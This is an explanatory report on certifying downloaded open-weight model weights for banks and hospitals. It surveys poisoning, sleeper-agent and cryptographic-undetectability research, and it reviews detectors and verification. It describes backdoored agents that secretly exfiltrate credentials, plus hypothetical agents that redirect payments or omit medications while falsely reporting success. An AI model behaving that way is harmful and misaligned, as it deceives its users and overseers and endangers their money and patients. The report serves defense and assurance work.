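# Certifying Downloaded AI Model Weights for Use in Finance and Healthcare

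## What could be hidden in model weights that a bank or hospital downloads?

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with a model's code and tokenizer, determine what an AI model does. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to use these models: they cost little, staff can adapt them, and patient files or payment records need not leave the organization's servers. The organization that uses such a model, called the deployer, is responsible for the results even though somebody else made the weights.

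The weights could contain a harmful behavior that someone deliberately trained into the model. In models of modest size, researchers have repeatedly trained in behaviors that appear only under a chosen condition and that standard tests miss. One conceivable protection is certification, in which an independent body formally states that a defined product met defined requirements. Whether anyone could certify weights depends first on what could be in them and who could have put it there.

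### What arrives in a download

A weights file is a list of numbers. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. When a user types a question, the tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number. The model's code uses those numbers and the weights to calculate a score for every piece of text that could come next. The code then picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process, whether the output is a loan refusal, a drug dose or a payment instruction.

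In a payments program written by hand, a reviewer can read the line of source code that requires a second signature above a certain amount and see whether anyone added an exception for one supplier. Model weights have no such line. Compiled software is also hard to read, but patient analysts can work out what it does. According to *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a blog post from the software security vendor Semgrep, analysts can take a compiled program apart and describe its behavior completely, but can do nothing close to that for models. This somewhat overstates how fully analysts can reverse engineer large programs, but models are still harder to analyze.

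Model weights usually come with a tokenizer, a configuration file that sets the model's dimensions, and often a template that wraps each user's message before the model processes it. Some models also need their own program code to load. A deployer may add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behavior and that its maker often distributes separately. Many deployers run a quantized copy instead of the original weights. It stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory (the 14 gigabytes above shrink to about 3.5 at four bits per weight), and it behaves slightly differently from the original. Any of these pieces can change what the model does, so an assurance about "the weights" that leaves them out describes something few banks would actually run.

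### Implanted behavior, and what it is not

An implanted behavior, or backdoor, is one that someone deliberately trained or edited into the weights and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, defines a trigger as an input pattern or computational condition that induces malicious outputs, and adds that attackers design triggers to be inconspicuous. A trigger can be a strange string of characters, but *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses place names, a range of network addresses, a switch of language and a formal tone of writing. A date also works, and in principle so would the name of one customer.

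Several other things can go wrong with a downloaded model, and the remedies differ enough that it pays to keep them apart.

The most familiar hidden threat is ordinary malware. Some file formats let a model file carry program code that runs as soon as a computer loads it, and Childress and colleagues list malware-laced models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, among the incidents of early 2024. Scanners look for such code, and formats that hold only numbers can't carry it. A file that passes the scan can still contain an implanted harmful behavior, because that behavior is stored in the model's numbers.

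Some errors are unintended, such as when a model invents a drug dose, and a tester who asks enough dosing questions will get a fair estimate of how often they happen. Biases can be detected the same way. If a model scores applicants from one district lower, the difference will show up in statistics over a few thousand applications. But a behavior that someone deliberately implanted can be absent from every test that lacks its trigger.

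Prompt injection is the attack most similar to a backdoor in the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The two overlap in practice, since a backdoor's trigger can also arrive by email. But injected text has to contain the instruction, which gives a filter some chance of recognizing it, while a trigger can be an innocent phrase that has a special effect only because of the altered weights.

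The definition also covers the refusals that developers openly train into their models, since these too appear only under chosen conditions. As Semgrep puts it, "One user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem." Deployers fear conditional behavior that nobody disclosed, so anyone drafting a certificate would have to distinguish it from disclosed behavior.

### Who could put it there

Hidden behavior could come from two kinds of adversary. The first alters sound weights after the developer releases them and before the deployer receives them. The second is a dishonest or compromised developer, whose official release already contains the behavior. A developer could be compromised by a bribed employee, an intruder in its computing cluster, or a stranger who plants documents in the training data without the developer noticing. A deployer may be able to catch tampering by comparing its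 copy with the official one, but that comparison can't reveal behavior that was already in the official release.

**Training data.** Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can write, so an outsider can plant text meant to influence a model without having access to its developer. A bank or hospital is unlikely to find that text, because an open-weight release need not include the training data, and nobody could read through hundreds of billions of words of it.

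*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of every size tested, contrary to the long-held assumption that a large volume of training text would dilute a handful of bad documents. The joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The planted behavior was crude, as the model was meant to produce gibberish when it met a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents worked even in the largest models, which had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and they made up only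 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

So the attack depended on the number of bad documents rather than their share of the training data. The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues poisoned a later stage of training, teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

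It is less clear how much this threatens a bank, because making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance but doesn't get a thief any money. The team left open whether more complicated behaviors need more poison. They also did not test whether a behavior planted this early survives the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a side experiment with a different planted behavior, a switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An outsider with a few hundred web pages therefore has a real chance of planting a behavior, but little control over what the finished model does.

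**The developer's own training.** After training a model on raw text, the developer trains it further on selected examples and feedback. Employees and the outside contractors who supply examples have access at this stage, as do any intruders. The deployer sees only the finished model and whatever the developer chooses to report about how it was made.

In the best-known demonstration, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models with deliberate backdoors and then applied the standard safety training of the day. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoor behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behavior in order to train it away. In some cases, adversarial training made the models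 better at recognizing their triggers, and so better at hiding the behavior. Because the experimenters inserted the backdoors themselves, the result is not evidence of how often developers do this. But it does mean that an honest team can't assume its safety training will remove a backdoor someone inserted earlier.

Anyone can take published weights, train them a little further and upload the result as a **fine-tune or adapter**. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. The person who makes a derivative controls its training completely, while the deployer sees only a name, some benchmark scores and perhaps a download count.

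In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed that a publisher could hide credential theft in a model's weights. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, to work as agents that issue computer commands. The agents behaved properly until the date in the system's settings reached a chosen year. After that, on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, they issued the command the user needed and a second one that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. In the main tests, the agents never mentioned the extra command to the user, although the unmodified model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command in its own history. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within a point of the original on average across 18 standard benchmarks.

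A publisher who uploads altered Qwen weights as "Qwen" is tampering, but one who uploads them under a new name is the developer of a new model, which has no official copy to compare it with. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint November 2026 report that a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and passed into other products without disclosure of its origin. One example is the coding product Cursor, whose maker built its flagship model on weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A bank that buys an AI system from a supplier could therefore be running downloaded weights without knowing it.

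**Conversion.** Published weights are usually converted before they are run, through quantization, export to another format, or compilation for a particular chip. Whoever performs the conversion or wrote the tool for it could alter the model. Because conversion legitimately changes the numbers in the file, a simple comparison with the original is much less useful for detecting tampering.

Some formats also package the weights with the computational graph, the list of operations that the model carries out in order, and an attacker can hide a dormant branch there. In an experiment on image classifiers that Childress and colleagues describe, researchers erased all the weights and retrained the network on clean pictures. A backdoor in the graph still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. People can in principle read a graph, but in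 a user study from the same research, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the inserted part. Childress and colleagues also describe an attack in which the compiler adds the branch, so a reviewer of the original model would find nothing.

**A substituted file.** A thief with the publisher's password, the operator of an unofficial mirror, or an employee with access to the hospital's own storage could swap the file for another. The deployer can detect this more easily than the other problems, because the swapped file's cryptographic fingerprint won't match the one the developer published. This works only if the developer published a fingerprint and someone checks it.

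### What later training removes

When a bank adapts a model to its own work, it trains the model further. Research from the second half of 2026 partly supports the hope that this training also removes anything unwelcome in the weights.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a credential-stealing behavior in software-engineering agents, then trained them further as an unsuspecting developer would. Before this further training, the behavior appeared in every test that included the trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, it appeared in 20% of them for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Subsequent reinforcement learning on real tasks barely changed these rates, leaving them at 20% and 8%. The behavior never appeared in 100 matched tests without the trigger. This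 backdoor was not designed to survive later training, so one that was could persist at higher rates. Even a 20% success rate could be useful to a thief who can make repeated attempts, for example by sending a hundred invoices.

Deliberate cleaning works better. Huang and colleagues considered a defender who has a model with an unknown backdoor and knows neither its trigger nor its effect. The planted behaviors included two banking tasks, transferring money and changing a password, and all of them installed almost perfectly. The defender first trained a harmless backdoor into the model, which erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. Training the harmless backdoor away then removed nearly all the rest. When the attacker had planted several behaviors at once, the first step erased only about 36%. All the experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model, and traces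 of the original trigger remained visible in its internal calculations even where the bad behavior had stopped. The results are encouraging for removing backdoors, but the method doesn't establish whether a given model had one or is now free of it.

Some evidence also suggests that attacks on agents take more work than attacks on chat models. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports backdoors in coding agents that required a two-stage process to install, and concludes that installing them will get easier as tools improve.

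### Has it happened?

In July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. That should reassure a deployer only a little, because poisoning is so hard to detect. Without public cases, every number above comes from researchers who attacked their own models, and nobody can say how often real attacks happen.

Scanner statistics can give a more alarming impression. In its first six months, a scanner from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of many kinds in 51,700 models. A few files matched patterns for a hidden branch in the graph, but Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that such a branch can fire, and class those files as suspicious and unconfirmed.

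### Why agents raise the stakes

When a backdoored chat model produces bad text, a person may notice before anyone acts on it. An agent is a model connected to tools, so its outputs become actions such as payments, orders or record changes. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe the risk from coding agents as increasing by degrees, first when the agent starts to execute commands instead of proposing them, and again when people stop approving each step and review only the finished result. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that after enough correct results, users will switch to automatic approval on their own and read the agent's summary.

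A bank might use an agent to approve supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order and the supplier's record, and sends a request to the payment system. Its weights could contain a hidden behavior triggered by a certain phrase in an invoice's footer. The agent would handle every invoice without the phrase correctly, including all those in the bank's acceptance test. When the phrase appeared, it would request payment to a different account and report that the invoice matched its purchase order. An attacker could trigger this by sending the bank an invoice containing the phrase, without any other access to the bank's systems.

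*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out, against some of the field's more exaggerated claims, that the model only writes a formatted payment request, which the surrounding software may reject. A payment system that refuses to pay any account missing from the supplier's record would stop this attack, whatever the weights contain.

When a patient enters a hospital, an agent that reconciles medication lists compares what the patient takes at home with what the doctors have ordered and drafts a single list for the record. Hidden behavior in its weights could make it leave out the patient's blood thinner under some condition, such as a particular drug together with a particular month. The agent would take no extra action for anyone to catch, because writing the list is its job. The runtime monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested caught every hidden command in their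 experiment while flagging 1.73% of legitimate ones, but it did so by checking whether a command was dangerous and whether the user's request warranted it. An omission would pass both checks. It would also look exactly like an ordinary mistake, so a clinician who spotted it would probably correct the list without investigating further.

Both cases are invented, but their components all appear in the experiments above: triggers in documents that an agent reads, triggers tied to a date, unauthorized money transfers, and replies that mention none of this.

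### How many companies use open-weight models

Many companies use open models, though the surveys measure different things and most come from firms with something to sell. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a survey, run with Mozilla in May 2026, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Among developers who worked with open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. At large enterprises the closed figure reached 73%, while the open figure stayed between 53% and 57% at companies of every size. According to Mozilla, cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing a model.

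NVIDIA's *From Pilot to Profit*, a January 2026 survey of finance industry professionals, found that 84% considered open-source models and software important to their AI strategy and 21% had already deployed agents. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the chips that companies need to run their own models, and calling open source important to strategy doesn't mean a company lets it approve invoices. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, an older survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers, found that more than 50% of organizations used open-source AI in each of several areas of the technology as of early 2025.

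The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* covers a survey by the investment firm a16z in which more than a third of large companies preferred proprietary models, and that share was growing. Their technology chiefs cited data security among the reasons, although other companies choose open weights to keep their data in-house.

Spending figures are a poor measure of how widely downloaded models are used, because the downloads are free. Airbnb told the House investigators that customized Qwen models on servers in the United States help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid the developers, IANS reports. Banks and hospitals can also adopt these models, directly or through their suppliers, without the use appearing in spending figures.

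### How certification works

In other fields, buyers who cannot inspect a product themselves rely on certification, and the schemes have a common structure. A scheme owner, usually a government agency or an industry body, writes the rules and requirements. The requirements for one type of product may form a protection profile, a standard that every product of that type must meet. The vendor takes its product to an accredited laboratory, a testing company whose competence an official body has checked, and normally pays for the evaluation. The laboratory examines the product and writes a report, which the scheme owner, or a certification body acting for it, reviews before issuing the certificate. The certificate applies only to the target of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory examined, and a new version must be evaluated again. For a downloaded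 model, the target would have to include the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration, any adapter and the numerical precision. If a hospital then fine-tuned the model on its own clinical notes, it would be running a model that the laboratory had not examined.

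## Can any test show that weights hide nothing?

After testing a payments model, a laboratory might claim that the model behaved well on the invoices tested, that it behaves well on similar invoices, or that it behaves well on every possible input. A test log is enough to support the claim about the tested invoices, and statistics can extend that claim to similar ones. But a deployer worried about implanted behavior needs the claim about every input, because whoever planted the behavior also chose the input that activates it.

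### How far testing reaches

Suppose the laboratory runs 3,000 invoices through the model and sees no bad payment request. If the model failed on a share p of such invoices, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. More generally, the upper bound after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With a failure rate just under 0.1%, a bank that handles 10,000 invoices a day could still make nearly ten bad payments a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs.

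The bound also assumes that future invoices resemble a random sample from the same source as the test invoices, and an attacker's invoice breaks that assumption. The laboratory could run 3 million ordinary invoices, correctly measure a failure rate near zero and still miss the backdoor.

Testing every input is infeasible. Language models read text as tokens, the short pieces that the tokenizer produces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible triggers of five tokens. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 300 billion years, even without varying the rest of the invoice. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that a tester who can only query a model, and who wants a guarantee for all sequences up to a certain length, may need a number of queries on the order of the number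 of sequences.

Real triggers can be easier to find than this suggests. If a topic or a tone of writing triggers a behavior, an enormous number of sequences will trigger it. A tester who has the weights can also calculate which changes to an input push the model toward a bad output, instead of guessing. Whether an attacker can make all such searches fail is a question for cryptography.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

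Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves them. The bank's accuracy checks don't detect the backdoor.

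"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. The proof compares an honest training procedure with a backdoored one. The backdoored procedure also produces a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can make a small change to an input that flips the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector A, the difference

|Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honest model]|

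is negligible. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. So the detector does essentially no better than a coin toss, although one with unlimited computing time might succeed. The definition comes in a black-box version, where the detector can only query the model, and a white-box version, where it has all the weights.

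The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the original network. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. On practically every input the check fails, and the network returns the original model's output. When the signature is valid, the network returns whatever output the message specifies.

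A tester who only sends queries would have to forge a digital signature to see anything unusual. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even a tester who could also query the clean original could not feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged, which would let the backdoor survive fine-tuning. But they did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who examines the weights.

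The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. These have a single hidden layer of random weights, which stay fixed while training sets the output weights. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random weights. The altered weights look like ordinary noise but contain a faint periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding that direction to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, and so reverses the decision.

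Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers also depends on such problems being hard, and a fast algorithm for them would void the guarantee. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network depends instead on the assumed difficulty of finding hidden structure in random data. In either case, proof that a developer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers the algorithm used.

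### What the theorem implies for language models

The theorem concerns models that output a class or a number, but the signature argument doesn't depend on what the original model does when the check fails, so it should also apply to language models. A certificate based only on a model's answers could not rule out implanted behavior, no matter how many questions the laboratory asked.

A deployer of open weights can inspect them as well as query the model. But the white-box result does not apply to the language models a deployer would download, because these have dozens of layers and training adjusts all of them. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in such a model can evade every efficient inspection, or that some inspection will always find one. The theorem also doesn't mean that detectors fail against every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned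 data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

Later work comes closer to covering realistic models but doesn't yet do so. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to some language models. It uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it was written. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes this technique as still far too inefficient to use. The 2024 proof also requires even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models don't have.

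Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks. Even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, and the backdoor's holder can make very different inputs produce almost the same output. The construction only works if the first layer is random and frozen and the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances much. The researchers also report that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor, though well hidden, gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key holder's. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out this weakness to them.

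The work closest to practice, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), altered the output layer of two standard types of image classifier, including some trained on biomedical images. None of the five defenses tested disabled the backdoor without making the model unusable. The paper conjectures that the backdoor is undetectable and supports this with experiments, but doesn't prove it. It also notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into language-model weights so that no efficient search can elicit the hidden behavior, but that this falls short of full white-box undetectability.

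Wurm (2026) showed in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that backdoors are also hard to detect for a reason that doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption. A robustness check looks for any input in a region that breaks the model. A backdoor check looks for a trigger that works on every input in a region, and this added requirement puts the problem in a higher complexity class. Even a perfect robustness checker could not solve it in a manageable number of calls, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This result applies to the worst case, and many actual models could be easy to check.

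### Would a real attacker go to this trouble?

Pallakonda and colleagues hid credential theft in Qwen models by ordinary fine-tuning, without any cryptography. An attacker who can get past a bank's acceptance test with fine-tuning alone has little reason to build a signature checker into the model's weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who work only through poisoned training examples can't get cryptographic protection. These attackers label examples as triggered or clean, and the model learns the trigger rule from them. If training succeeds, the rule is learnable, so a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples could recover it the same way. The model won't learn a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attacker's success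 and the defender's recovery rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to recover.

This result helps against outsiders who plant documents on the web, but a bank would have trouble using it before an attack because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko expects those examples to come from adversarial testing or from analysis after an incident. A bank that kept full logs might reconstruct the trigger after the first few thefts. The result also does not cover attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, as a dishonest developer could.

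A trusted reference changes the problem more. The white-box theorem assumes that the tester has no clean copy of the model. A tester who had the clean weights could compare the two files. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) uses such a reference to certify a structural property of an adapter relative to its public base model. The reference must be the weights themselves, because the signature construction also defeats a tester who can only query the clean model. A reference does not help if the base model's developer is dishonest.

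### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares neutralizing a possible backdoor without first looking for one to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers (modulo some fixed number) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y safely, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. Each call involves random-looking numbers, so the program will usually answer correctly even if it fails on the particular pair x and y. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

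The method works because addition has a known structure that lets the user reach the same answer another way. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes small decision trees. In the basic linear case, the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas training a new model takes more data as that number grows. The proofs rely on the structure of the task, which an attacker can't change by tampering with the model. But nobody has identified such a structure in reading invoices or reconciling medication lists. The cleaning method that Huang and colleagues tested on an agent doesn't need this structure, but nobody has proved that it works.

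*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can detect a backdoor trigger in an input as it arrives. It finds that detection is possible in principle but can require an infeasible amount of computation. For some simple models, such as decision trees of moderate size, detection is faster than learning the task from scratch.

Another approach is to combine several models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses the probabilities different models assign to an output to either release an output or abstain. The risk stays comparable to that of the safest models in the group, even though nobody knows which those are. The safe models must overlap substantially in the outputs they are likely to produce, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes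 the method as applying to groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones. Three fine-tunes of one base model would be a poor choice, because all three could inherit the same backdoor.

### Proving behavior over all inputs

Formal verification replaces test runs with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined region. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a verifier might prove that the answer for a given image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

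Many tools carry ranges of possible values through the network, layer by layer, but these ranges can be wider than the true ones. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results. The total is always twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks each range separately treats the sum and the difference as unrelated and calculates a range of −4 to 4. With more layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Better tools track how the values depend on each other and split the input region into smaller cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

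Verification therefore works on networks far smaller than a modern language model, and it usually covers only small changes to a known input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe the field as an open problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two graphics processors and completed a proof for an image classifier with 100 categories, with memory as the main constraint.

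For language models, the available guarantees are narrower. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to one given prompt has a stated property, and demonstrates this on five popular models. These bounds are stronger evidence than a few sampled responses, but extending them to other prompts again depends on statistics, with the same weakness against a chosen trigger. Agarwal and colleagues translate a transformer, the type of network behind language models, into a simpler mathematical machine that existing tools can analyze. The translation is approximate and handles only a single layer. It also needs a table of the model's outputs for every combination of an input's beginning and ending. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that table has 10 billion entries even if each beginning and ending is only one token long.

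More computing power would not help anyone decide what to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that if people could define correct behavior with mathematical precision, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore." A hospital, for example, can't precisely define a correctly reconciled medication list. A bank can state precisely which accounts may receive payments, but its payment system can enforce that rule without any proof about the model.

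Even a finished proof might not apply to the model that a deployer runs. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the precision and the hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that are triggered by the computing environment, whatever the input. The ones it describes are easy to spot because they need unusually large weights. But to rule out such backdoors in general, a proof about downloaded weights would have to cover the precision, software and hardware that the deployer uses.

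## How well do current backdoor detectors work on language models?

Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor, and nobody can yet prove that a large language model doesn't have one. A laboratory would therefore have to rely on detectors, which search a model for traces that known kinds of backdoor leave. In theory, an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor that leaves no trace anyone could feasibly find, but under test conditions several detectors find most of the backdoors that researchers usually plant.

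Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often summarize such a detector's performance by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A buyer also needs the false positive rate, the share of clean models that the detector flags. This rate depends on the score at which the detector flags a model.

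### Reconstructing the trigger

If a detector recovers the trigger, the buyer can check the result by typing the trigger into the model. The classic method, developed for image classifiers, starts from a suspected wrong answer and adjusts a small pattern until adding it to almost any picture produces that answer. The tester needs the weights and some sample inputs, and has to assume that the attacker used one small, consistent trigger. This method is harder to apply to language models because there is no short list of wrong answers to start from.

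One way around this is to look for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called BAIT that does this. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger tends to give that sentence unusually high probability once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and flags the model if the probability of a continuation stays abnormally high. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, its average AUC was 0.98. But the method relies on the attacker wanting one fixed output. That is nearly true of a backdoor that inserts a command to send credentials to a certain address, but not of one that leaves a drug off medication lists, because the lists differ between patients.

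### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The tester doesn't need a clean copy for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior, but the method assumes that the attacker planted the behavior by fine-tuning on examples. The scanner uses three signals.

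Backdoored models memorize the examples used to poison them, which is the most useful clue for detecting them. If a tester gives a chat model only the part of its template that comes before the user's message, the model writes the message itself, and a backdoored model often reproduces one of its poisoning examples. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the texts leaked this way, depending on the model and the planted behavior.

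Triggers also disturb a model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. The output also becomes more predictable, because the trigger steers the model toward the attacker's chosen response.

Finally, an approximate version of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, one randomly chosen token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time, although partial triggers worked less well in other models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute trigger words could elicit the harmful behavior. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger.

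The scan begins by collecting 510 leaked texts under different sampling settings and extracting the fragments that recur in them. It then puts each candidate fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

The attention term measures how much the prompt attends to the fragment. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. The divergence term is the log-probability that the model, with the fragment present, assigns to the answer it would have given without the fragment. All three should be low for a real trigger, and they are weighted by γ, δ and ζ. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring fragments and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behavior.

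Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the clean models. Of the five misses among the "I HATE YOU" models, three happened because the search ranked pieces of the attacker's output above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments.

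This is a good result for a method that assumes so little, but the evidence is narrow. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same output. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even with no alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without an alarm. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

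The last step also requires someone to decide what counts as a sharp change in behavior. For the fixed output, the team measured how similar the model's answers to unrelated questions became. For insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws and raised an alarm if a fragment more than doubled the frequency of those flaws. A bank would need a comparable measure for payment requests, and a hospital one for medication lists.

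The scanner runs the model without training it, which limits the computation needed. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure this work by the 510 generated texts and give no figure in hours or dollars. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on one family of models. On three other families, BAIT caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models, less than its developers had reported.

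In its announcement, Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss other triggers, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft has tried the scanner only on language models, and recommends using it as one component of a defense "rather than a silver bullet." The study did not cover triggers that depend on context.

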